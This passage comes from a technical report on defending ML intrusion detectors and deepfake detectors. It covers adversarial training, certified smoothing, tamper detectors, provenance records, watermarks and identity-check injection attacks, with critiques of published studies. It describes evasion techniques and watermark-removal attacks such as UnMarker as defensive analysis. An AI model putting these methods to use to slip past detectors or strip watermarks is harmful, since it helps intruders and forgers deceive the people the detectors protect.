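
min over θ of the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ in S ]

The part in brackets is the evader's problem from earlier, the largest loss that any permitted change in S can cause. The defender chooses the parameters θ that minimize the average of this worst loss over the training data. In each round of training, the algorithm attacks the current model, usually with PGD, and updates the parameters on the altered inputs with their correct labels. It has to repeat the attack every round because each update changes the model. With ten PGD steps, each round takes roughly eleven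 gradient computations instead of one.

The stolen upload shows how this changes what the model learns. Compare its linear detector, under the same budget of 0.15 per feature, with an alternative that has smaller weights:

| | Original | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute weights | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Score, unaltered | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Loss, unaltered | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Worst score within the budget | −0.06 | 0.045 |
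| Worst loss within the budget | 0.72 | 0.67 |

The original has a lower loss on the unaltered flow, so ordinary training selects it. Adversarial training selects the alternative because it still raises the alarm after the worst permitted change. However, the alternative is less certain about the unaltered flow, and such differences can reduce accuracy across a whole dataset.

Training covers only the changes in S. A detector that has learned to resist pixel changes of 8/255 may still fail on a latent attack or a resized picture. For network traffic, S should contain realisable changes, as in Jin and Apostolaki's experiments with PANTS, where retraining improved robustness by 52.7% on average.

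### Gains on familiar data and losses on new data

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested whether adversarial training still helps when the attacker's data or model differs from the defender's. The title comes from an earlier framework for classifying such mismatches. They trained five face-forgery detectors on FaceForensics++, a collection of manipulated faces, then trained new copies from scratch on 80% ordinary and 20% attacked images. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and FPBA, a method designed for fake-image detectors that alters pixels and frequencies. All three had a perturbation budget of 9/255.

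The test images came from FaceForensics++ and from Celeb-DF-V2, a collection made with a different face-swapping method. These are the success rates, averaged over the five detectors and all three attacks:

| Attacks used in training | Familiar data, attack built on same type of detector | Familiar data, other type | New data, same type | New data, other type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
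| PGD | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| FGSM | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| FPBA | 28.6% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 51.7% |
| All three | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three, built on all five detectors | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

On familiar data, every strategy helped a great deal, and the most varied training helped most when the attacker used a different type of detector. Performance on unaltered images hardly declined. The AUC stayed between 0.94 and 0.96 on familiar images and rose slightly, from 0.80 to as much as 0.83, on new ones.

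The averages don't show how much the protection depends on the attack used in training. When training used PGD, PGD attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but FGSM and FPBA each still succeeded about 30% of the time. When training used FGSM, the stronger PGD attack succeeded 51% of the time.

On new data, four of the five strategies in the table made the detectors easier to fool. Serrano and colleagues suspect that the models had overfitted to traces of the attacks in their training images. The fifth strategy, training on FPBA, slightly lowered both success rates.

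The study's percentages don't match its claims about some strategies. For example, it reports that PGD training reduced attack success on new data by 10%, but that figure compares the success of PGD alone before training with the average of all three attacks after it. The average success of all three attacks rose from 53.0% before training to 58.4% after.

These success rates also count images that the detectors would have misclassified without any attack. The AUC on unaltered new images was 0.80, so there must have been many such errors, and small differences in the last two columns may have little to do with attacks.

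The strong results on familiar data have a more serious weakness, because Serrano and colleagues built all the test attacks on the original, unhardened detectors and never computed new ones against the hardened detectors. The 1.1% therefore measures resistance to old attacks, and an attacker with access to the hardened detector might do much better. The researchers also appear to have prepared the attacked training images in advance, whereas the formula above requires a new attack in every round. Preparing them in advance takes less computation but may leave weaknesses that repeated attacks would have exposed. In CivicBench, the adversarially trained Tau-Anchor did better on new generators, so adversarial training doesn't always lead to poor results on new data.

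### Adding higher-order frequency statistics

In adversarial training, the defender has to guess which attacks to include. In their USENIX Security paper *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026) avoid this by giving the detector additional measurements and training it without any attacked images.

They start with the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes an image as a mixture of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. Each pattern has a coefficient that gives its strength. Many detectors use the mean and variance of such coefficients, or something close to them. Shahjahan and colleagues add skewness, which measures how lopsided the coefficients are, and kurtosis, which rises when a few coefficients are far from the rest:

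kurtosis = average of (value − mean)⁴ / variance²

The regular patterns that many generators leave show up as a few unusually strong frequencies. Shahjahan and colleagues argue that an attack can make the mean and variance of the coefficients look authentic without removing these spikes. Kurtosis can differ even when the mean, variance and skewness match. For example, a set of five coefficients of 1 and five of −1 has a mean of 0, a variance of 1, a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 1. A set of eight coefficients of 0, one of 2.24 and one of −2.24 has the same mean, variance and skewness, but a kurtosis of 5.

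They tested the method against an attack that Abdullah and colleagues published in 2024. The attacker adjusts the generator itself, rather than adding noise to a finished picture, until the generator's pictures fool a substitute classifier and still match a prompt, such as a smiling face. Against these fakes, D³ was the most accurate of seven recent detectors, at 81.9%, and the other six scored between 49% and 66%.

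Shahjahan and colleagues also retrained five older detectors with the added statistics. The table gives the fall in each one's detection rate under the version of the attack that used a CLIP-based substitute:

| Detector | Fall in detection rate, original | Fall with added statistics |
|---|---|---|
| DCT | 88% | 10% |
| DE-FAKE | 40% | 12% |
| CNN-F | 71% | 15% |
| Resynthesis | 74% | 25% |
| Patch-Forensics | 73% | 59% |

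The improvement is large for every detector except Patch-Forensics, which already classified small patches separately. For DE-FAKE and Patch-Forensics, the original figures differ greatly from those Abdullah and colleagues published, and the discrepancy is unexplained.

The modified D³ raised accuracy on one attacked collection from 81.9% to 97.2%, and by about 13 percentage points on average over seven. (The paper's average of 16.7% is a relative gain.) Some of the gain could come from familiarity with the type of fake, because the modified version was trained on unattacked pictures from the same family of fakes as the test, while the original used its published parameters. But versions with fewer statistics reached only 79% to 85% accuracy, which suggests that familiarity was not the main cause.

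It's less clear that kurtosis was responsible for D³'s improvement. The modified D³ makes three descriptions of each picture: one of the original, one of a copy with its patches shuffled and rotated, and one of the noise left after removing the content. According to the paper, it then applies the DCT across these three descriptions and computes the statistics from the three resulting coefficients. The kurtosis of any three numbers that aren't all equal is exactly 1.5, so it would be the same for authentic and fake pictures. If the code matches the paper, something else must have improved D³. This objection doesn't apply to the other detectors for which the paper describes statistics over many coefficients of the picture itself.

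Shahjahan and colleagues tested the method against an attacker who knew about it, but only in a preliminary experiment. They adjusted fakes so that their kurtosis matched that of authentic pictures in each frequency band. The improved DCT detector's detection rate fell by about 30%, slightly more than the 28% drop in the worst of the ordinary tests. The result is encouraging, given that the attack directly targeted the new measurement, but it covers only one detector and one attack, and the researchers say it needs more experiments.

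The method also helps little against added pixel noise. On RAID, the modification raised D³'s average precision only from 0.857 to 0.873; this score measures how well a detector ranks fakes above authentic pictures. Shahjahan and colleagues left RAID out of their main evaluation because its pictures were visibly degraded. Training the modified D³ took more than two weeks on a high-end graphics processor, while the simpler detectors took one to just over four days.

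### A guaranteed radius from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee, whereas all the methods so far rely on tests, which can show only that particular attacks failed. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each copy and reports the most common verdict. A small change by an attacker shifts all the noisy copies slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the verdicts.

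For noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the verdict can't change as long as the attacker moves the input by less than the certified radius

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here p₁ is the probability of the most common class, p₂ that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With noise of 0.25 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so

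R = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.32

To see why, suppose a model raises an alarm for everything on one side of a flat boundary. If noise leaves an input on the alarm side 90% of the time, the input must be 1.28 standard deviations of the noise, or 0.32, from the boundary. Moving it straight towards the boundary by that distance reduces the share of alarms to 50%. A flat boundary is the worst case, because no other model with the same 90% share can drop to 50% after a smaller move.

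The radius is a straight-line distance calculated across all the input's numbers. Changing each of the upload's three features by 0.15 moves the upload by 0.26, which is within the radius. A 224-by-224 picture has 150,528 numbers, and changing each by one step out of 255 moves the picture by 1.52, almost five times the radius. The certificate would cover one-step changes to only about 4% of the picture's numbers.

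The defender has to estimate p₁ from a limited number of noisy copies. If 900 of 1,000 copies raise an alarm, the defender can be 95% confident that the true probability is at least about 0.88, which reduces the radius to about 0.30. On a network with a million flows a day, classifying 1,000 copies of each would take a billion runs of the model a day. More noise can increase the radius, but it also makes inputs harder to classify. If doubling the noise to 0.5 reduced p₁ to 0.7, the radius would shrink to 0.26.

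The certificate also does not show that the verdict is right. If the smoothed detector misses a fake, the certificate guarantees that it will also miss every slightly altered copy.

### From features to packets

Adding the same amount of noise to every input suits pixels better than traffic features, which differ in meaning and distribution. *BARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore learns how much noise to add to each feature, so that the certified region fits the model's decision boundary more closely. It certified larger regions than earlier smoothing methods on three traffic-analysis systems, including the Kitsune NIDS. On average, it took 99% less time than methods that compute an exact guarantee.

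BARS summarises the region by averaging the largest permitted change in each feature. An operator should also look at the separate values. Limits of 0.50 and 0.01 average about 0.26, but an intruder may control the feature with the 0.01 limit. The features also cannot always reach their separate limits together. In a round region with a radius of 0.32, changing two features by 0.30 each gives a distance of 0.42, which is outside the region. *Robustness Certification for DNN-Based Network Traffic Classifiers via MARS* (2024) extends the idea and enlarges the certified region but, like BARS, it certifies features.

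An intruder changes packets, and even a small change can alter the features a lot. In the password-guessing example, five dummy packets raised the average packet size from 100 to 233 bytes. If the detector measures this feature in units of 100 bytes, the change is 1.33, about four times a certified radius of 0.32. The certificate is still correct, but it doesn't cover this attack. Liu and colleagues found the same problem in practice when NetMasquerade evaded two systems protected by a guarantee on features.

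To certify packets, a defender would have to show that every change the intruder can make keeps the features inside the region. This may be possible for delays if the server closes slow connections. It is harder for dummy packets, because the intruder can usually send more of them, and each one changes several features at once. *CertTA*, by Yan, Liu and colleagues, distinguishes padding and delays, which add to existing values, from dummy packets, which change the sequence. Its certificate is meant to cover both kinds of change. Any such guarantee covers changes only up to a certain size, and an intruder who can make larger changes can exceed that limit.

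### Detecting inputs that someone has altered

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and adds a second detector that looks for signs of tampering. In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) built two such detectors for a NIDS that learns to reconstruct normal traffic and raises an alarm when it reconstructs traffic poorly.

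Two new detectors defend against an attack called PANDA, which represents 235 packets as rows of bits in a 235-by-235-pixel image and uses FGSM to change only the 32 columns that record timing. The first detector measures what share of the NIDS's reconstruction error falls in those columns and raises an alarm at 16% or more. The second uses a small separate model trained on unaltered timing data and flags sequences that this model reconstructs poorly.

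| | Share of error in timing columns | Separate timing model |
|---|---|---|
| Altered sequences tested | 39,058 | 1,342 |
| Altered sequences missed | 111 | 19 |
| Unaltered sequences flagged | 2 of 39,058 | 1 of 1,342 |

The method that measures the share of error caught only 28% of altered port scans and 24% of altered service-detection attacks on a smart light bulb. Those attacks made up at most about 150 of the 39,058 altered sequences, so they hardly affected the overall detection rate. At least some of the unaltered sequences were ordinary attacks, so the few false positives don't show how often the method would flag benign traffic.

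The attack was not yet practical. When Bunzel and Siwakoti saved the altered traffic as real packets, they had to round the times to whole microseconds and keep them in order. This undid most of the changes, and the NIDS's scores returned almost to their original malicious values. They tested the method in the table's first column on altered pictures that had never been converted to packets. They tested the other method on saved packets, which is more realistic, but the original NIDS could probably have caught most of the saved attacks on its own.

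Both methods also monitor exactly the features that this attack changes. An attacker could avoid them by altering packet lengths instead, or by keeping the timing changes small enough to look normal. Bunzel and Siwakoti assumed that the attacker didn't know about the new detectors and left informed attackers for later work. A detector of this kind is easy to add because it doesn't change the original model, but its false alarms add to the existing ones.

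### A simpler model instead of a defence

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* argues that much of this effort may be unnecessary. It reports tests of about 2,200 configurations of neural networks, with one to five hidden layers and 12 to 123 features, against FGSM, PGD and a close relative of PGD. Attack success generally rose with the number of layers and with the number of features, though models with 12 features were sometimes easier to fool than models with 30. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, made little difference.

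The recommended design has one hidden layer, about 30 features and the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. When attackers could change each feature by up to half a standard deviation, the largest budget tested, their attacks on this model succeeded less than 30% of the time. Against deep models with all the features and adversarial training, attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time if the model used ReLU and nearly 100% of the time if it used either of two smoother activation functions.

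The benefit of fewer features fits the earlier arithmetic for linear models, where extra inputs usually let the attacker lower the score further. That arithmetic alone is a good reason to remove features that add little to detection. However, the experiment kept the 30 features that were most useful for prediction, not the 30 that were hardest for an intruder to change. Combining this selection with the perturb-ability score would take both properties into account.

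ReLU's apparent advantage is more doubtful. A ReLU unit's gradient is exactly zero wherever its input is negative, so a gradient attack gets no direction from that unit. The paper itself attributes ReLU's success to this effect, known as gradient masking. An attack may then fail even though an evasive input exists. An attacker who tries random changes, or computes changes using a smoother substitute model, may still find one.

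The comparison with adversarial training also changes several things at once, since the simple model has fewer layers and fewer features than its rivals. The experiment shows that a simple model can beat a complicated one that was adversarially trained, but it doesn't test whether adversarial training would also help the simple model. All the attacks changed feature values directly, on one dataset, and none made blind changes to real traffic.

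Before any attack, the recommended shallow model caught 99.9% of malicious flows and trained in about 8 seconds, compared with 31 for a five-layer model on the same features. But it raised about 91 false alarms for every 10,000 correct alarms, while the five-layer model raised about 2 (calculated from precision). The attacks considerably lowered the shallow model's confidence even when they didn't change its classification, so an operator who raised the threshold to remove the extra false alarms would probably let more of the attacked flows through.

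### The methods compared

The measured gains come from different tasks and attackers, so their sizes don't rank the methods.

| Method | Protects against | Measured gain | Cost | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing perturbable features | Changes that affect only those features | Such changes lose all effect; accuracy stayed within 0.1 points after retraining | Retraining; some extra false alarms | Attackers may control some features that score zero |
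| Adversarial training | Changes like those used in training | Attack success on familiar data fell from 86% to as little as 1% | Several times the training computation if attacks are recomputed each round | Old attacks only; often worse on new data |
| Higher-order frequency statistics | Fakes from a generator adjusted to fool classifiers | Fall in detection rate shrank by 20% to 89% | One day to more than two weeks of training | Only a preliminary test with an informed attacker |
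| Randomised smoothing | Any change smaller than the certified radius | Radius of 0.32 in the worked example | Often hundreds or thousands of model runs per input | A guarantee on features doesn't cover packets |
| Detecting altered inputs | Timing changes of the kind PANDA makes | 98.6% to 99.7% of altered sequences caught | A second detector and its false alarms | Attackers didn't know of it; most changes vanished in real packets |
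| Simpler model | Gradient attacks on feature values | Attack success under 30%, against more than 50% for defended deep models | More false alarms than a deeper model | Gradient masking may hide evasive inputs |

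## Adding safeguards around the model

Every defence in that comparison still lets some inputs evade the model, so the operator also has to plan for the model being wrong. The rest of the system can use evidence that the attacker's change doesn't affect, give the attacker less feedback and limit the harm when an attack gets through.

### Evidence the same change does not affect

The password guesser in the earlier example can pad and delay packets, which alters the features a NIDS computes. Neither change affects how many wrong passwords reach the file server, and the server's log records each one. The log is hard to evade because the attack depends on the guesses it records.

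| Evidence | Unaffected by | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature rules on packet contents | Delays and dummy packets | Encryption, or an attack nobody has recorded |
| The server's login log | Any change to packet sizes or timing | Fewer guesses, or an intruder with the right to delete the log |
| Total data each machine sends out per day | Splitting, padding or delaying connections | Spreading the upload over many days |
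| Programs each workstation starts | Any change to traffic | Using only programs that staff also use |

Servers and workstations should copy their logs to a separate machine immediately, because an intruder who later takes control of a computer can erase the logs stored on it.

A second model trained on the same flow features adds much less protection, because samples that fool one model often fool another, as the PANTS tests showed.

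### What a second check adds

Take a network with a million flows a day, 100 of them malicious, and a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate. It raises 95 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so roughly one alarm in twelve is real. Now suppose intruders learn to evade it and its detection rate falls to 40%. A second check that catches 60% of the remaining malicious flows raises the total to 76:

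total = d + (1 − d) × m = 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.76

Here d is the first detector's detection rate under attack, and m is the share of its misses that the second check catches. If the two checks make independent errors, m is the second check's detection rate. If the change that fools the first also fools the second, m can be zero and the total stays at 40. The operator can't get m from a vendor's detection rate for the second check, and has to measure it by running that check on altered flows that the first detector missed.

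The second check also has false alarms. With the same 0.1% rate and independent errors throughout, the daily counts are:

| Arrangement | Caught before evasion | Caught under evasion | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 95 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Alarm if either check fires | 98 | 76 | 2,000 |
| Alarm only if both fire | 57 | 24 | 1 |

Requiring both checks to fire nearly eliminates false alarms, but an intruder then needs to evade only one of them. At five minutes each, 2,000 false alarms a day would take 167 hours to review. A sensible compromise is to send alarms raised by both checks to an analyst immediately and have software group the rest by the machine that triggered them, so that an analyst can dismiss 50 alarms from the same faulty printer together. The last row's estimate of one false alarm is optimistic, because a new backup job may trigger both checks.

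### Limiting what the attacker learns

An attack like NetMasquerade, which learns from blocked connections, can learn nothing from a detector that only alerts an analyst. An operator can therefore let signature rules block traffic automatically while the model only raises alerts. The intruder may then work out the rules, but not the model. But an attack that only the model recognises will continue until an analyst reacts. Where a few minutes matter, it may be worth letting the model block traffic too, even though this gives the intruder information about it.

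If the model must block connections, the operator can limit how many answers an attacker gets. If the operator isolates any machine after 20 blocked connections, an intruder whose probes are blocked half the time gets about 40 answers from each machine. The intruder then needs 25 machines to collect 1,000 answers, about the fewest that NetMasquerade typically needed. Liu and colleagues' tests showed that giving occasional wrong answers helps less.

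A service that checks media can return a verdict without the score, limit queries per account and delay its answers. A delay slows only an attacker who needs each answer before choosing the next query. With an hour's delay, 1,000 queries take about 42 days if each depends on the previous answer, but an hour if they are sent together. Attackers who make blind changes or use a substitute model don't need the service's answers.

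### Noticing that the detector has begun to miss

Drift monitoring compares recent traffic, or the detector's recent scores, with those from the training period. It can show that the network has changed, but it's poor at detecting a few dozen evasive flows. In the example, evasion removes 55 correct alarms a day from a total of about 1,095. If the total normally varies by 100 from day to day, a drop of 55 won't stand out.

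The detector's record on confirmed intrusions is far more sensitive. Suppose host logs reveal 60 of the 100 malicious flows each day. Before evasion, the detector would have caught about 57 of those 60, and afterwards about 24. The same counts give an estimate of how many malicious flows there were in all, including those that nobody saw:

estimated total = (found by detector × found by logs) / found by both = (40 × 60) / 24 = 100

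Since the two sources together found 76 attacks, about 24 escaped both. This estimate is reliable only if the sources' errors are independent. If both tend to catch the same easy attacks and the overlap is 36, the estimated total falls to 67. The operator would then think that about three attacks had escaped, when the true number was 36.

Analysts can also check unflagged flows for missed attacks, but these are so rare that a random sample is very unlikely to include one. With 60 missed flows among about 999,000 that raised no alarm, a sample of 500 has a 3% chance of containing at least one. If 30 of the 60 were among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged flows, a random sample of 500 from that group would have a 78% chance of containing at least one. An attacker who pushes the score far below the threshold would still escape this review, so analysts should also trace every confirmed intrusion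 back to its flows.

### Making a miss less costly

A file server that locks an account after ten wrong passwords limits an attacker to ten guesses per account, even if the NIDS misses every connection. An intruder can also do less damage from a workstation that can connect to only two servers than from one that can reach them all. These limits don't depend on recognising the attack, so they don't weaken when the attacker learns to evade the model.

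The same reasoning applies to false alarms. A bank that holds a suspicious transfer for a day can still release it, and a platform can remove a wrong label from an authentic news video more easily than it can undo the effects of deleting the video.

### Provenance records

A media operator has no server log but may be able to check a file's provenance record. This is signed information, attached to the file, that states its origin and edits. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which was formed in 2021 and whose members include Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Adobe. Companies usually call the records Content Credentials.

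To make a record, the camera or editing program computes a hash of the file, a short code that changes if the contents change. It combines the hash with claims about how the file was made and signs the result with a private key. Anyone can recompute the hash and check the signature against the signer's certificate. If someone alters the file without adding a new signed entry, the hash no longer matches.

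A successful check shows what the signer claimed, that the record belongs to the file and that the file still matches the record. As TV Technology's *The AI Dilemma* explains, it doesn't prove that the claims are accurate, that nothing happened to the file before the first signature or that the signer deserves trust. If a signing camera photographed a fake on a screen, the photograph would have a valid record. Someone with a stolen key could sign anything until the owner noticed and revoked the key.

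The time of capture is another weak point. PetaPixel's *Photo Mechanic to Support C2PA, Giving Photographers Proof of Authorship* (2026) quotes Camera Bits, which makes software for press photographers, as saying that most cameras that sign photos lack timestamps. Without a trusted timestamp, someone could pass off a real photograph from an earlier war as current, and its signature would still be valid.

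Records are also easy to lose. Screenshots, file format changes and social media uploads can all strip them, according to Glitchwire. A missing record therefore usually means little, but it means more where one should exist, such as when a picture arrives unsigned from a news agency whose cameras sign all their pictures.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a faint signal in the pixels or sound, which a matching detector can find with a statistical test. Because the signal is part of the image or sound, it can survive handling that strips a signed record. In July 2026, a hoax image of the US senator Mitch McConnell still carried the mark of SynthID, Google's watermarking system, after people had taken screenshots of it and shared them on several platforms, as The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reported.

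| | Provenance record | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| What a valid one supports | The signer made these claims, and the file hasn't changed since | A tool that adds this mark made or edited the file |
| What it leaves open | Whether the claims are true | How much the tool changed |
| What absence shows | Little, since many files never had one or have lost it | Little, since another generator may have made the file |
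| How it gets lost | Screenshots, uploads, new file formats | Heavy editing or deliberate removal |
| How someone could forge it | A dishonest signer, a stolen key or a photographed screen | Adding the mark to an authentic file |

Suppose 200 of 1,000 submitted pictures are synthetic, half of those carry a readable watermark, and the check wrongly finds a mark in 0.1% of authentic pictures. It finds marks in 100 synthetic pictures and about one authentic one, so a mark is strong evidence that a picture is synthetic. About 899 pictures have no mark, and 100 of them are synthetic, so finding no mark lowers the chance that a picture is synthetic only from 20% to 11%. If just one synthetic picture in ten carried a mark, the chance would fall only to 18%.

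*How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) describes a check that Google added to the app in November 2025. It looked for a SynthID mark to show whether Google's own AI had generated or edited an image. The check could miss a fake from another company's generator, which might have no such mark, and could find the mark on an authentic photograph if somebody had used Google's AI to brighten the sky.

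### How well watermarks survive removal

In *UnMarker*, Kassis and Hengartner tested an attack on seven published watermarking schemes. The attack needs neither knowledge of the scheme nor feedback from its detector. Even for the most resistant scheme, the detector recognised only 43% of the marked images after the attack. Kassis and Hengartner conclude that watermarking is not a viable defence against deepfakes. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* reports that the attack worked more than half the time on different AI models, including those using SynthID. According to the United Nations University (UNU), the attack cut SynthID's detection rate from 100% to about 21%.

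UNU also wrongly describes any detection rate below 50% as no better than chance. A detection rate beats chance if it is higher than the false positive rate. A check that recognises 43% of marked pictures and falsely flags 1% of unmarked ones would raise 430 correct alarms and 10 false ones on 1,000 of each. Finding a mark is therefore still good evidence. The attack mainly reduces what anyone can conclude from not finding one.

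In a 2024 challenge at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, teams tried to remove watermarks from 300 images in each of two tracks, and were told the watermarking methods in only the first. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) reports that after the winning attacks, the detectors still found 3.7% of the marks in the first track and 4.3% in the second, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. That is about 11 and 13 images, so keeping the methods secret made almost no difference. Teams could have their results scored at most five times a day, so a tight limit on feedback didn't protect the marks either. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) reports that the team that came fifth of 65 removed the mark from all 150 images that used one of the methods.

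The average SSIM between the marked and cleaned images was 0.82 for the method whose effect on image quality Shamshad and colleagues call negligible. That is slightly worse than the SSIM for the smallest changes in RAID, and Eddoubi and colleagues declined to call those changes imperceptible.

Later tests found UnMarker less universal than its name suggests:

- In *MarkNull* (2026), detectors for eight schemes that hide a string of bits still read an average of 92% of the bits correctly after UnMarker, where guessing would give 50%. The paper's own attack reduced the average to 53%.
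- *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) found that UnMarker's result on one scheme depended heavily on an extra editing step. The detector recognised about 96% of the marks without this step, but only 18% with it.
- *DeMark* (2026) describes UnMarker as causing noticeable quality loss and taking up to five minutes per image. Five minutes would hardly deter someone with one important fake, but it would slow down someone making thousands.

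All three papers present rival attacks, so their researchers had a reason to emphasise UnMarker's weaknesses. They disagree about which attack works best on which scheme, but none of their findings gives a reason to trust the watermarks. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) reports that adding a second mark can remove the first, which might happen by accident if someone edits a picture with two companies' tools.

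Watermark developers have responded to claims of removal by disputing them and by promising less. In 2026 a programmer claimed to be able to remove SynthID marks and insert them into other pictures, which Google denied, according to TechYes' *Google synthid ai watermarking system reverse engineered* (2026), a copy of a report by The Verge. Google DeepMind had warned when it announced SynthID that the tool "isn't foolproof", as Wired's *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them* noted. One person Wired interviewed defended watermarks as harm reduction that would catch less determined forgers. Given the results of the removal tests, that is a fair description of what watermarks can still do.

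OpenAI argues for using watermarks and signed records together, since a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot while a record can contain more information. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) proposes putting two different kinds of watermark in each picture to withstand the UnMarker attack.

### Adoption in 2026

Use of both methods grew quickly in 2026, mostly for marking AI output. *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* (Richardson and Kohli, 2026) reports that Google had put SynthID marks on more than 100 billion images and videos by May, and that OpenAI, Kakao and ElevenLabs were adopting the system. People had used the check in the Gemini app 50 million times, about once for every 2,000 marked images and videos. In July, C2PA (2026) announced that TikTok had labelled over 3 billion items as AI-generated. This figure combines signed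 records, watermarks and labels that creators added themselves, so it doesn't show how often the signed records survived.

According to PPC Land, European law has required providers of generative systems to mark synthetic output in machine-readable form since 2 August 2026, and a code of practice completed in July calls for at least two layers of marking for images, audio and video. Google signed the code. An open model that someone runs at home may still add no mark, which gives forgers a good reason to use one.

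Signed records of authentic footage are spreading more slowly. Google's Pixel 10 phone signs photographs, and Richardson and Kohli expected Pixel 8, 9 and 10 phones to sign video within weeks of their announcement. Instagram planned to label pictures with such records. But as of February, Camera Bits had no release date for C2PA support in its program Photo Mechanic. The news agency AFP expects to finish only a proof of concept for video in early 2027, according to TV Technology's *AFP, Dalet To Collaborate On News Video Provenance, Authenticity*. For now, a newsroom can't treat footage as suspicious just because it is unsigned.

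Wider access to checking tools also conflicts with the advice to limit feedback. Kassis and Hengartner point out that attacks which rely on a watermark detector's responses become ineffective when providers restrict access to it. Google has instead widened access to its check by adding it to Search and then Chrome. Public access is probably still worthwhile, because some removal attacks need no feedback and a check can expose hoaxes only if people can use it. Operators can still cap repeated checks of near-identical files.

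### Checking the path from the camera

Remote identity checks usually ask the applicant to film their face. In a presentation attack, the fraudster holds an object such as a mask or a screen up to the camera. In an injection attack, the fraudster replaces the camera's data before the system extracts any features from it, as in the face-swap cases described earlier. According to a Biometric Update report on a talk by the head of a testing laboratory, good liveness checks easily recognise a screen, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera.

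Even a perfect deepfake detector wouldn't solve this problem. Persona (2026), a company that sells identity checks, points out that a fraudster can inject real footage of an identity-theft victim. Image analysis correctly finds nothing wrong, because the footage is real and shows the right person. The system also has to establish that the video came from a physical camera, during the current session, through unmodified software.

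CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024) is the first European specification for testing defences against these attacks. It distinguishes the injection method (how the false data enters the system) from the instrument (the false data itself). A laboratory tests defences against both and checks whether legitimate users still get through. The laboratory rates each attack by the time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the product it requires, along with factors such as access to the victim's biometric data.

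The specification doesn't cover presentation attacks, which have their own ISO/IEC standard, attacks at other points in the system, or the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms. Even if a product passes, a buyer therefore needs separate evidence on masks and screens, and on any secure chip meant to authenticate the camera. The specification is also provisional. CEN approved it in October 2024 for an initial three years, with a consultation after two years on whether to make it a full European standard.

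Test results should also state the number of attack attempts. iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* reports that the company's product blocked every injection attempt in 40 days of independent testing. As with false alarms, 300 attempts without a success would still be consistent with a true attack success rate of 1%. The paper also reports that the product rejected 1.3% of genuine users, which would mean turning away 1,300 of every 100,000 genuine applicants.

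When an organisation already knows the customer and a mistake would be expensive, confirming a request through a second channel is often better than examining the face more closely. A bank can call the number it has had on file for years, or ask for approval in an app on a device the customer registered earlier. An employee who receives a payment order on a video call can hang up and ring the manager back. The contact details must not come from the request itself. A code sent to a phone the fraudster controls adds no protection, and neither does a second check if the same change fools both. New customers have no earlier channel, so the bank may need to ask for a branch visit or a transfer from an established account in the same name.

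### Using a score in a newsroom, a bank and a court

The probability that a file is fake depends on the detector's score, on how likely a fake was before the test, and on how often the detector is wrong about similar files, so a score of 0.95 does not mean a 95% chance that the file is fake. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and flags 5% of authentic files at its threshold. The starting probabilities below are invented, and the last column shows the results if forgers have cut the detection rate to 40%.

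| Setting | Chance of a fake before the test | After an alarm | After no alarm | After no alarm, with evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsroom, suspicious video | 50% | 95% | 10% | 39% |
| Bank, new applicant | 1% | 15% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Court, disputed recording | 20% | 82% | 3% | 14% |

Evasion weakens a clean result as evidence more than it weakens an alarm. In the newsroom, the probability that a flagged file is fake falls only from 95% to 89%. Alarms are not as reliable if someone has altered an authentic file to make it look fake, as in the CivicBench tests.

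News editors can use a detector's score to decide what to investigate first, but they shouldn't publish or reject a video because of it. They can ask for the original file, contact the person who recorded it and look for other footage of the same event. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* also suggests doing a reverse image search and checking the original file's metadata. The checking tools can also fail. Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking site, found that when users uploaded another file in the same chat, Gemini kept returning the SynthID result for the first one. Google told the site on 16 July that it had fixed the problem. Starting a new session for each file and testing the tool on a file of known origin would guard against similar faults.

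A bank has too many applicants to investigate each one by hand. Among 100,000 applicants with 1,000 fakes, the detector in the table would raise 900 correct alarms and 4,950 false ones. Rejecting everyone it flags would turn away almost 5,000 genuine customers, so the bank should ask flagged applicants for another form of proof. Passing the detector shouldn't be enough to unlock large transfers, because a fraudster who fools it also passes. The bank can start new accounts with low limits and raise them as the customer builds a history.

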